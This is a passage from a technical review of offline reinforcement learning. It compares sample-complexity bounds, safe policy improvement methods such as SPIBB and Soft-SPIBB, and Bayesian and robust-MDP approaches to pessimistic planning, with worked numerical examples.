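The fourth power in the derivation lies between the powers in the first and last rows. Using a fresh part of the data in each round adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ), which gives the fifth power in Rashidinejad and colleagues' result. Reusing the data removes that factor, and replacing the full range of values with their observed variance removes one more.

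Variance reduction, in the third row, first estimates a reference value and then estimates only the deviations from it. It reaches the best rate only when ε is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and this condition means a loss of at most 0.01, which requires a sample of about 10 billion times S·C*.

No method can improve on the bound in the last row in the worst case, except by constant and logarithmic factors. For γ of at least 2/3 and ε up to 1/(42(1 − γ)), Li and colleagues construct two MDPs and a data distribution with a given clipped coefficient. If the sample is smaller than c′·S·C*_clip/((1 − γ)³ε²), then for any method, there is at least one of the two MDPs where it has probability at least 1/8 of returning a policy whose value is more than ε below optimal.

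The two theorems match only in how the sample size scales. The proofs use about 3 million for c and 1/25,088 for c′, so the sufficient sample is about 76 billion times the necessary one, even without the logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues describe these constants as conservative, but the theorem can't be used to decide how many records a hospital or a mailing firm should collect.

### Good plans from a poorly estimated model

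A problem with 10,000 states and ten actions has 100,000 state-action pairs and up to a billion transition probabilities. With C*_clip = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible value), the formula gives 20 million transitions, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. That is 200 per pair on average, so if a pair has thousands of possible next states, most of its transition probabilities are estimated as zero.

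The plan can still be good, partly because planning needs only the average next value, as with equal sampling, and partly because a valid pessimistic penalty keeps the planner from overrating pairs with little data. The optimal policy uses only 10,000 of the 100,000 state-action pairs, so the other 90,000 can have hardly any data. Equal sampling would take 100 million transitions by the same formula.

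The requirement is smaller still if C*_clip is about 1/S, because the formula then no longer depends on the number of states. This happens when the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in a few states and nearly all the data come from those states, so the remaining states hardly affect the result. Li and colleagues warn that real data often fall outside this favourable range.

### When a needed pair has no data

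If the optimal policy uses a state-action pair that the behaviour policy never tries, C* is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Suppose B had no trials but would always succeed. The planner would choose A and lose 0.3 if A is worth 0.7, and further trials of A would not reduce this loss. The data would be the same if B always failed, so no method could distinguish the two cases.

Yin and Wang bounded a planner's loss when some state-action pairs have no data, as when a doctor uses only one treatment. For a problem with H steps, they define an artificial MDP in which every pair without data gives zero reward and leads to a state where all later rewards are zero. The loss is at most a fixed amount due to the missing pairs plus the usual estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

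The fixed part is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the optimal policy has used a state-action pair without data by that step. For example, suppose a problem has ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy needs an untried pair at the fourth step with probability 0.2. The rewards from steps four to ten may then be lost, so the fixed part is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The sum can never exceed the horizon H, which is the most any policy can lose. Some earlier bounds for missing data grew with the square of the horizon and could exceed any possible loss.

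### Bounds for a particular problem

C* records only the worst ratio, so one rarely visited pair can determine it for the whole problem. Yin and Wang replaced it with a sum over all the pairs. For n trajectories of H steps each, and apart from constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

Σ over h, s, a of d*_h(s,a) · √(Var_h(s,a) / (n · d_b,h(s,a))) + H³/(n · d_min)

Here d*_h and d_b,h are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the behaviour policy, respectively, visit the state-action pair at step h. Var_h is the variance of the sum of the reward and the optimal value of the next state, and d_min is the smallest positive d_b,h. The bound requires data for every pair the optimal policy uses.

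Yin and colleagues describe the main term as the product of two sources of difficulty, the randomness of the environment and the mismatch between the two policies. In their example, highway traffic is more predictable than city traffic, so learning to drive on a highway should take less data, even if speeds and positions are recorded in the same format for both.

Suppose the optimal policy spends 99% of its time at one pair that makes up nearly all the data, and 1% at a second pair that makes up 0.01% of the data. Then C* is 100. If both pairs have the same variance, each adds about 1 to the sum of d*/√d_b, for a total of about 2. The bound based on C* replaces this sum with √(S·C*) = √200, or about 14. The detailed bound is therefore about seven times smaller, so it gives the same guarantee with about one-fiftieth of the samples.

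If transitions and rewards are deterministic, every variance is zero and only the last term remains, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If only a few steps are random, only those steps contribute to the main term.

The last term weakens the bound for small samples because d_min is set by the least-tried pair in the data, even if the optimal policy never uses that pair. In the example, the main term for A is √(0.16/200) = 0.028, but the last term is 1/5 because B has only five trials.

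Yin and Wang also proved a lower bound for individual problems. For any given problem, there is a second one such that no method does well on both, and the unavoidable loss has the same form as the main term. The two bounds still differ by a factor of √(H/d_min), which is about 32 for ten steps and a d_min of 0.01. They attribute this difference to the proof technique.

### Keeping the behaviour policy where counts are low

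An organisation that already runs a policy, called the behaviour policy, may care less about finding the best policy than about avoiding a worse one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of devices that are hard to update once in use, and crops or treatments whose results take years to appear. They look for a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has a true value no lower than the behaviour policy's minus a tolerated loss ζ.

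Their method, SPIBB, needs to know the behaviour policy and uses a count threshold N∧.

1. For every pair with fewer than N∧ trials, copy the probability with which the behaviour policy takes the action.
2. In each state, give all the remaining probability to whichever well-tried action has the highest action value in the estimated model.
3. Recompute the action values for this policy and repeat step 2 until the policy stops changing.

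Suppose the data also contain 100 trials of a third action, with an estimated value of 0.5, alongside the 200 trials of A and five of B. The behaviour policy takes A about 65.6% of the time, the third action 32.8% and B 1.6%. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB leaves B at 1.6% and gives A the other 98.4%, which raises the estimated value from 0.64 to 0.70. With a threshold of 5, B counts as well-tried, and SPIBB always chooses it, as plain planning does.

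A planner with penalties would stop using B. SPIBB keeps choosing B as often as the organisation does now, so the small risk from B remains. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it, so it can drop an action with a poor record. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but the proof of the guarantee does not cover it.

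That guarantee holds for

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(2 · ln(2K·2^S/δ) / N∧) − G

where V_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have, K is the number of state-action pairs, and G is the improvement in the estimated model. The square root is essentially the radius that Weissman's bound gives for a pair with N∧ trials when every state is a possible successor. It matters only for the pairs that SPIBB may change. Plain planning has a similar guarantee with a threshold a quarter as high, but every pair has to meet it.

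### Why users tune the threshold

G is unknown before planning. Without it, solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = 32·V_max² · ln(2K·2^S/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

For a small problem with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6 and its multiplier is 1.28 million. Each state-action pair that SPIBB may change therefore needs about 33 million trials.

Users therefore treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and Laroche and colleagues used values such as 10 and 20. With a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is 128, although no policy can lose more than 2 when values lie between −1 and 1. It takes about 82,000 trials per pair just to bring that term down to 2, so the evidence for SPIBB at the thresholds people use comes from experiments.

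The penalty method also has a guarantee relative to the behaviour policy, because its loss bound holds for any comparison policy. If rewards are never negative and the data match the behaviour policy's visits, every ratio of visits is 1. For the same 25 states, the leave-one-out penalty then requires about 140 million transitions in total. SPIBB's formula requires more transitions because it needs an accurate distribution at each changed pair, while the penalty needs only an accurate average.

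Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5-by-5 grid in which a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The behaviour policy had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 data sets and recorded each method's mean result over all runs and over its worst 1%.

Plain planning improved on the behaviour policy on average but quite often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with very large data sets. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that a few state-action pairs had still been tried only once or twice. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the behaviour policy's value, with a slight exception for low thresholds and data sets of ten trajectories.

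The pessimistic methods in the comparison were harder to use. Robust planning with L1 balls did worse than plain planning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and did not head for the goal. Another method subtracted a constant divided by √N(s,a) from each reward. With a constant of 0.003, it matched SPIBB's best mean result, although it did very poorly in some runs on small data sets. It behaved like plain planning when the constant was 0.002 or less, and its policies also stayed in the middle when the constant was 0.004 or more.

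How much SPIBB helps depends on the behaviour policy. On random MDPs with 50 states and a poor behaviour policy, plain planning was better on average and safer than SPIBB, which changed that policy too little when data were scarce. With a very good behaviour policy, only SPIBB avoided bad results in the worst 1% of runs.

Hospitals and call centres often have records of what people did but no written policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) replaces the behaviour policy with the observed frequency of each action in each state. This adds a term to the tolerated loss, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. For the 25-state problem with rewards of at most 0.05 per step, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 62,000 trajectories, so not knowing the behaviour policy matters little compared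 with the threshold itself.

### Splitting outcomes into two-way choices

Most of the logarithm in SPIBB's threshold comes from 2^S, so the threshold grows almost in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the 2^S term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions.

For A, the first question is whether the action succeeded, which it did in 120 of 200 trials. The second is whether an unsuccessful trial was a partial success, which was true of 40 of the 80. The estimated probability of partial success is still 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general, a pair with k successors gets k − 2 intermediate states, each with a single action and two possible outcomes. Intermediate states add no reward or discounting, so every policy keeps its value.

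Later questions have fewer trials than the state-action pair itself, but this is not a problem because each intermediate state has only one action, so every policy matches the behaviour policy there.

With two successors, the factor 2^S in the threshold becomes 2² = 4. The new model has more states, at most S times K, which means more statements to share the error budget, but this only adds to the logarithm:

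N∧ = 32·V_max² · ln(8K²/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)

The transformation appears only in the proof. The planner runs SPIBB as before with a lower threshold.

When there are only two outcomes, the planner can also replace Weissman's bound with an interval based on the beta distribution. This interval is narrower but gives no simple formula for the threshold. The table shows the number of trials required per pair for four actions, with the other settings as before.

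| States | Original SPIBB | Two-way choices, Weissman's bound | Two-way choices, beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million | 13 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million | 22 million |

The threshold now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues report that the first change gives a tenfold reduction for about 100 states, but their formulas give a reduction of about fivefold there and tenfold at about 250 states. With four actions, the new formula is better from seven states upwards. They acknowledge that collecting more than ten million trials per pair is still impractical.

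Part of the saving compensates for not knowing each pair's possible successors. If every pair in the 25-state problem were known to have at most four, the original formula could use 2⁴ instead of 2²⁵ and would give 14 million.

Wienhöft and colleagues started from a tuned threshold, calculated the ζ it implies, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new formulas. They tested these on the 25-state grid, the 25-state Wet Chicken problem and a 376-state resource-gathering problem, with 1,000 runs for each data set size. On the grid, SPIBB with the beta interval began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data as the original SPIBB needed. In all three problems, the saving in data roughly matched the reduction in the threshold. The worst runs of plain planning fell well below the behaviour policy at several data set sizes in every problem.

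These results show that a lower threshold lets SPIBB improve sooner. They provide little evidence about the guarantee, because all three versions share a ζ that is far too large to rule out any outcome.

### A softer limit

A fixed threshold treats a pair with 19 trials and a pair with none in the same way. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the policy change a little at uncertain pairs and more at well-known ones. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

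Σ over a of e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where π_b is the behaviour policy and e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks with 1/√N(s,a). Here ε limits the change of policy.

With only A and B and an error budget of 0.1, e is 0.19 for A and 1.21 for B. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B uses 0.014 of the allowance ε. With ε = 0.1, the planner can raise B's probability from 2.4% to about 9.5%. SPIBB would either leave it at 2.4% or raise it to 100%.

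Soft-SPIBB guarantees a loss of at most ε·V_max/(1 − γ) if the new policy is no worse than the behaviour policy in any state, judged by the behaviour policy's estimated action values. For γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, this bound is 20ε. One round of policy improvement satisfies the condition, but further rounds may not.

For more rounds, Nadjahi and colleagues must also assume a limit on how fast the error bounds can grow along the behaviour policy's path. The resulting guarantee worsens with the cube of the effective horizon, and Wienhöft and colleagues cite a later comparison that found the assumption rarely holds. Although this guarantee is weak, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in the experiments of Nadjahi and colleagues, both on average and in its worst runs.

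### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, by Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), further reduces the data SPIBB needs. If several state-action pairs are known to share the same transition probabilities, as when one component can fail in many situations, the planner can add their counts before applying the threshold. It can also discard actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. The two changes made SPIBB more data-efficient by several orders of magnitude on the paper's benchmarks.

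*Deep SPI* (2025) questions whether count thresholds can work at all in large problems. It argues that when states are images or the memory of a video game, a data set is unlikely to contain every state-action pair, and SPIBB's threshold is too high to allow any change to the baseline policy. Raising the discount factor γ makes the threshold even higher. Going from 0.95 to 0.995 multiplies it by 100, even if V_max stays the same.

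Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object to SPIBB, because it is only as safe as the behaviour policy and copies that policy's risky actions wherever data are scarce. They build an interval MDP from the counts and compute, for each state-action pair, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. A shield then removes every action for which this probability is below a chosen limit, and SPIBB plans with the remaining actions.

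Suppose the shield requires at least a 50% chance of avoiding failure. With the Hoeffding intervals from the example, the worst-case chance is 69% for A and 31% for B. The shield therefore removes B, which SPIBB alone would have kept at 2.4%. On four benchmarks, combining the shield with SPIBB improved both average and worst-case results, most clearly when there was little data. In most cases, it also prevented unsafe policies.

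Using the method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The limit applies only to the risk from the current state onwards, so small risks can accumulate. A policy that takes a permitted 5% risk ten times in a row fails about 40% of the time.

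## Can prior knowledge make the bounds tighter?

B's bounds are wide because they have to hold whatever its true probabilities are. Planners often know something about those probabilities in advance. A pest manager knows roughly how fast insects multiply, and an engineer may know that one radio link causes failures in many different states. Used well, such knowledge can tighten the bounds as extra trials would.

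### Updating a Dirichlet prior

The usual way to express prior knowledge about one state-action pair is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every possible set of successor probabilities a density. With three successors, the density is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · p₂^(α₂ − 1) · p₃^(α₃ − 1)

where the planner chooses the parameters α₁, α₂ and α₃. If the successors then occur N₁, N₂ and N₃ times, the probability of those data is proportional to p₁^N₁ · p₂^N₂ · p₃^N₃. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the counts add to the exponents. The posterior, which describes the planner's uncertainty after seeing the data, is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ + N₁, α₂ + N₂ and α₃ + N₃.

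Setting all three parameters to 1 gives a uniform prior. Adding B's counts of 4, 1 and 0 gives a posterior with parameters 5, 2 and 1. The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all three. The table compares the posterior with the Clopper-Pearson intervals at the same 98.3% level.

| B's outcome | Posterior mean | Posterior interval | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
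| Success | 0.625 | 0.227 to 0.934 | 0.212 to 0.998 |
| Partial success | 0.250 | 0.021 to 0.655 | 0.002 to 0.788 |
| Failure | 0.125 | 0.001 to 0.495 | 0 to 0.616 |

Failure now has a nonzero probability, but B's mean value is 0.75, while A's, with parameters 121, 41 and 41, is 0.70. A planner that maximises the posterior mean still picks B, so a prior does not remove the need for pessimism.

The posterior gives a tighter upper limit on B's failure probability because the uniform prior has the same effect as two more trials without a failure. The posterior chance that the failure probability exceeds x is (1 − x)^7, while Clopper-Pearson uses (1 − x)^5. The prior's influence also depends on how many outcomes the planner distinguishes. With ten outcomes and a uniform prior, the exponent would be 14 and the upper limit 0.29, although B would still have had only five trials.

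### What a Bayesian guarantee promises

If the prior is right, a 95% posterior bound holds with probability 95% given the observed data. People often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way. Petrik and Russel (2019) explain in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that a Bayesian guarantee treats the model as random and the data as fixed, while a frequentist guarantee does the reverse.

A Bayesian bound can therefore be wrong too often for a particular true model. After five trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% posterior limit on the failure probability is 0.348. If the true probability is 0.35, five trials produce no failure 11.6% of the time, and the limit is then too low. The limit is never too low if the true probability is 0.3, and it is too low exactly 5% of the time when averaged over models drawn from the prior. The frequentist limit, which is 0.45 after the same five trials,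 is too low at most 5% of the time for every model.

A prior also gives bounds where there are no data. Under the uniform prior, an untried action with the same three outcomes has a value above 0.158 with probability 95%, while the frequentist lower bound is 0. Whether the 0.158 bound is meaningful depends entirely on the prior.

### The percentile criterion

With a posterior over models, each policy has a distribution of possible values. The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest value y such that

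P(value of the policy ≥ y | data) ≥ 1 − δ

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) note in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that δ = 0 gives the worst case and δ = 0.5 the median. The percentile reflects only uncertainty about the model, since the value for each model is already an average over chance outcomes.

With δ = 0.1, the criterion gives 0.66 for A and 0.59 for B, so the planner picks A. It does not have to divide δ between the two actions. The data determine the choice, so the posterior probability attached to the chosen action is the same however many others the planner considered, and the optimizer's curse does not arise if the prior is right.

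Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proved in 2010 that optimising the criterion is NP-hard when there are several steps. Researchers therefore compute a lower bound on the percentile, usually by robust value iteration over a rectangular region.

The Bayesian version of a confidence region is a credible region, a set that contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. It rarely has a formula, but a computer can find it by sampling.

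1. Draw many possible distributions for a state-action pair from its posterior.
2. Compute their mean, and the L1 distance of each sample from it.
3. Sort the distances and take as the radius the one that leaves only the pair's share of δ beyond it.

For B, with a share of 0.05, the radius is 0.67, less than half the 1.384 from Weissman's bound. The worst distribution in the credible region has an expected value of 0.416.

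### A region need not contain the true model

Petrik and Russel argue that even this is more cautious than necessary. Let V̂ be the values that robust value iteration computes. These values are valid lower bounds for the resulting policy if, at every pair,

min over p in the region of Σ p(s') · V̂(s') ≤ Σ P(s'|s,a) · V̂(s')

A region that contains the true distribution always satisfies this condition, but so do many regions that don't contain it. The condition concerns a single average, so the region only has to include a distribution whose average is at least as bad as the true one.

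In the example, the values of the outcomes are known, so the region for B can shrink to a single point. B's value exceeds 0.535 with posterior probability 95%, and the distribution with probabilities of 0.41 for success, 0.25 for partial success and 0.34 for failure has exactly that expected value. A region containing only this distribution has no chance of including the true model, but its lower bound is still valid with probability 95%. The table compares this bound with the earlier ones, allowing an error probability of 0.05 per action.

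| Method | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst model in Weissman's L1 ball | 0.591 | 0.208 |
| Hoeffding penalty | 0.613 | 0.353 |
| Worst model in the credible region | 0.625 | 0.416 |
| Posterior bound on the value itself | 0.650 | 0.535 |

If B's outcomes kept occurring with the same frequencies, its bound in the last row would exceed A's by the tenth trial. With the Hoeffding penalty, this took 19 trials.

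In a problem with several steps, V̂ depends on the region, so the planner does not know V̂ before choosing the region. Petrik and Russel's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between choosing the region and computing V̂.

1. Start a list of value functions with one reasonable guess, such as the values in the posterior-mean model.
2. For each pair and each listed value function, use posterior samples to find the level that the average next value exceeds with the required probability.
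3. Build the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every listed value function, some distribution whose average is at or below that level.
4. Run robust value iteration with these balls.
5. Stop if the balls also reach the required level for the new values. Otherwise add those values to the list and return to step 2.

Nothing ensures that the loop ends, so in the published version of *Beyond Confidence Regions* the program switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

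That version also warns that the method does not give frequentist guarantees. Given the data, V̂ is a fixed set of numbers, so the posterior probability that one average is too high is easy to compute. In a frequentist analysis, V̂ varies from one data set to another, along with the errors in the counts. This dependence is why penalty methods had to split the sample or leave out one state at a time. Conditioning on the data removes the problem only for someone who accepts the prior.

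### How much the bounds improve

Petrik and Russel first tested a single action leading to five states worth 1 to 5, with a uniform prior and 200 simulated data sets of each size. At a 95% level, RSVF gave a false bound about 5% of the time, as an exact method should. The credible regions and the Hoeffding regions never gave one, so their bounds were looser than a 95% level requires.

They then tried two complete MDPs. In RiverSwim, where a swimmer moves against a current, a uniform prior made the credible regions only slightly better than Hoeffding's, while RSVF improved on both by a much larger margin. The second problem was a pest population with 20 levels, with an exponential growth model as the prior. The credible regions gained more from this prior, and RSVF again did better. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), an earlier paper by the same authors, reports that RSVF's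 advantage over credible regions was almost a factor of two on a similar pest problem.

The comparison favored Hoeffding's regions, because they treated every successor missing from the data as impossible. Even so, none of the methods gave a false bound in either MDP, so RSVF was also too cautious there. The 2018 paper attributes this to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the balls, and rectangularity. The number of posterior samples is a separate concern, because with 1,000 samples per pair and 40 pairs sharing the error budget, each bound in the pest problem depends on the lowest two or three samples.

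Changing a region's shape can help as much as changing its size. Behzadian and colleagues proved that the guarantee from a credible region falls short of the best percentile by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the region's largest span, where the span at a state-action pair is the difference between the highest and lowest average next value that the region allows. A region can therefore be large in directions that hardly affect the value without weakening the guarantee much. They use this by weighting the errors in the L1 distance so that the region allows less probability to shift to or from successors with extreme values.

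*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) reports the effect on RiverSwim with 100 samples per state and action. The table gives the guaranteed return at the 95% level. "Largest error" means the region limits the biggest error in any one probability instead of the sum of the errors.

| Region | Equal weights | Weights from the value function |
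|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, L1 | 490 | 655 |
| Hoeffding, largest error | 490 | 7,156 |
| Credible, L1 | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Credible, largest error | 2,210 | 17,943 |

Two differently shaped Hoeffding regions gave the same guarantee of 490, which suggests that they guaranteed only what the planner could secure in almost any model. Adding the prior raised the guarantee to about 2,300, and adding the weights then raised it more than ninefold. With the weights but no prior, one frequentist region gave 7,156. But the inequality behind that region assumes the weights were fixed in advance, so a planner who derives them from the same data needs a further argument.

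### Percentiles without a region

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the region altogether. They draw models from the posterior and replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile:

V(s) = max over a of the α-quantile of { r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̃(s'|s,a) · V(s') }

P̃ is a model drawn at random from the posterior. Each round still multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so value iteration converges. If α = δ/S, where S is the number of states, then with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the result for any one policy is a lower bound on its true value in every state. If the posterior is close to normal, the quantile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the method subtracts a penalty much as VI-LCB does. For A, this gives 0.697 − 1.645 × 0.028 = 0.651, almost exactly the figure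 in the table of bounds.

Their paper shows that credible regions can be needlessly large. In one example, a posterior with parameters 10, 10 and 1 describes three successors worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. At an 80% level, the L1 credible region guarantees a value of 0.025, while the quantile gives 0.17. Behzadian and colleagues had used the same example and reached 0.16 with a weighted region. The exact quantile is 0.153, and no valid credible region can guarantee more, so 0.17 and 0.16 both seem to contain some sampling error, but the L1 region's 0.025 is still well below the exact quantile.

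The gap grows with the number of successors. Lobo and colleagues proved that with plenty of data there is always some direction in which a credible region extends further than the quantile method requires, by a factor of at least

√(χ²(S − 1, 1 − α)) / z(1 − α)

The factor's numerator contains a chi-squared quantile with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and its denominator is a normal quantile. At the 95% level, the factor is 1.5 for three successors, 5 for 50 and 20 for 1,000. A's bounds are consistent with this. The credible-region bound is 0.072 below A's mean value and the quantile bound is 0.047 below it, a ratio of about 1.5.

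In the experiments, policies were computed from one set of posterior models and evaluated on another by the 5th percentile of their returns. The inventory problem has 30 states and the pest problem has 50.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pests, small version | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
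| Hoeffding region, L1 | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The quantile method clearly beat the weighted region on the pest problems, but its lead on RiverSwim and the inventory problem was within the reported error. A method that maximises average return without any guarantee did slightly better than the quantile method on the inventory problem, scoring 461, and also beat it on two problems when the level dropped from 95% to 70%. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiments could not test what happens when the prior is wrong.

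The quantile method also needs many samples. With 50 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.001, so a planner with 1,000 posterior models would estimate the quantile from about one of them. Because the method takes a separate quantile at each pair, it ignores any link between the uncertainties of different pairs.

### Starting from a prior interval

An expert may be willing to give a range for a probability but not a whole distribution. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, start from an interval [l, u] for each transition and two strengths, n_min and n_max. The strengths say how many trials the prior interval is worth, at least and at most. If a successor appears k times in N new trials of its pair, the new limits are

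lower = (n·l + k)/(n + N), upper = (n·u + k)/(n + N)

For the lower limits, n is n_max if every successor's observed frequency is at or above its own lower limit, and n_min if any falls below. The upper limits follow the same rule with the directions reversed. The prior thus gets less weight when the data contradict it. After the update, n_min and n_max both increase by N.

Suppose an expert puts B's probability of failure between 0.2 and 0.4, success between 0.4 and 0.8, and partial success between 0.1 and 0.4, and gives these ranges the weight of between 5 and 50 trials. A record of one failure and three successes in five trials would fit these ranges, and would narrow the interval for failure to between 0.20 and 0.38. B's actual record has no failures, which contradicts the lower limit of 0.2 but none of the upper limits. The new lower limit for failure is (5 × 0.2)/10 = 0.10 and the new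 upper limit is (50 × 0.4)/55 = 0.36. The interval's width has grown from 0.20 to 0.26, as it should when the expert and the data disagree.

This does not happen for every conflict. If a pair has two successors with mirrored intervals, such as 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, then whenever one successor's frequency falls below its interval, the other's falls above its own. Both ends of each interval then use n_min, and under the rule as Suilen and colleagues state it, the interval shifts but gets narrower.

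These intervals carry no formal guarantee, because their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Suilen and colleagues' default prior runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, with strengths of 5 and 10. Given A's 200 trials in one batch, it puts the success probability between 0.571 and 0.619, an interval less than a third as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the true probability is 0.6, such an interval contains it only about half the time after 200 trials and about 5% of the time after 20,000. The limits still converge to the true probability as the number of trials grows.

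Suilen and colleagues also offer a version with Hoeffding intervals, which can carry a guarantee for a preset number of trials. (The paper divides the interval's half-width among the transitions. The guarantee requires dividing the error probability instead.)

Suilen and colleagues compared both versions with plain estimates and with UCRL2's confidence regions on six small problems, repeating each run 100 times. The planner gathered data optimistically and then computed a robust policy. On every problem, the prior-based intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy. On a chain of 30 states, unlucky early samples skewed the results of three of the methods. Their two versions recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed about 100,000. Plain estimates often overstated how well the policy would perform. The prior-based intervals seldom did, probably because assuming the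 worst at every state-action pair at once makes up for intervals that are too narrow.

The method can also adapt to a changing environment if the planner caps the strengths. Old data then stop accumulating weight, so new data can move the interval quickly. In a test that swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through, only the capped intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because it assumes that the distribution never changes.

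### Transitions that share parameters

Sometimes the transition probabilities are all unknown, but the relationships between several of them are known. In the simplest case, two transitions have the same probability, so the planner can pool their counts. Schnitzer and colleagues generalize this to any known formula that links transition probabilities to a few shared parameters. Their method needs no prior distribution, so its guarantee is frequentist.

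Their example is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through from a given position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The coefficients v₁ and v₂ depend on the position and are known, but the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. If the counts at one position give an interval [l, u], then

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

Each position contributes one such constraint, and the parameter values that satisfy all of them form a region. If every interval is correct, the region contains the true parameters, so projecting the intervals this way does not increase the probability of error.

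Suppose the first position uses only channel 1 and has an interval of 0.7 to 0.9. A second position uses both channels equally and has an interval of 0.6 to 0.7, so θ₁ + θ₂ lies between 1.2 and 1.4. A third uses only channel 2, and its few trials give an interval of 0.2 to 0.95. The first two constraints together put θ₂ between 0.3 and 0.7, which is much tighter than the interval from the third position's own trials. At a fourth position, which the rover has never visited, the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8. Its success probability must lie between 0.42 and 0.70, whereas separate intervals would allow anything from 0 to 1.

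Shared parameters also make planning harder, because they link the transition probabilities of different states. The region is then no longer rectangular, and finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues propose three larger regions that are easier to compute with and keep the guarantee.

- The worst case can use different parameter values at each state-action pair, as long as each choice satisfies all the constraints. This stays closest to the original region but requires a linear program for every pair in every round of value iteration.
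- The planner can compute the lowest and highest value of each distinct formula once, with two linear programs per formula, and then solve an ordinary interval MDP.
- The planner can compute limits for each parameter and ignore how the parameters constrain one another. This requires only two linear programs per parameter, but in the rover example it widens the fourth position's interval to between 0.38 and 0.74.

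The last option can give wider intervals than the counts alone, in which case the planner keeps the narrower limits. But it requires far less computation. One test problem, a betting game, has 185,209 distinct formulas but only three parameters, so this option solves six linear programs instead of 370,418. If the formulas multiply parameters together, the planner must first replace each product with linear inequalities that bound it, which loosens the region a little more.

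The three regions gave substantially tighter bounds than intervals with pooled counts did. The tests covered six families of models with up to 1.7 million states, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

The gain depends on having the right formulas, but a wrong formula can sometimes be detected from the data. If no parameter values satisfy all the constraints, the region is empty. With correct formulas this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty region is evidence against the assumed structure. The planner can then return to the separate intervals.

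## How close do the bounds come to the truth, and what does pessimism cost?

A lower bound on a policy's value should be false no more often than its confidence level allows, it should lie close to the true value, and picking the policy with the highest bound should give a good policy. A bound can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. If A is worth 0.7 and B 0.6, the worst-model bounds from Hoeffding's intervals, 0.591 and 0.208, are both correct and rank the actions properly, but B's is 0.39 below its true value. Lowering both bounds by the same amount would make them looser without changing the choice. Looseness affects the ranking only when it differs between actions, as it does when counts are uneven.

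### How often the bounds fail

With a budget of 0.05 per action, the Hoeffding penalty allows the bound to be false in up to 5% of data sets, but the actual rate depends on the true probabilities. If A's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its bound is false only when the estimate exceeds the true value of 0.7 by more than 0.087, about three standard errors. This happens in roughly one data set in a thousand. Variance is largest for an action that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails, and even its bound would be false in only about 0.7% of data sets of 200 trials.

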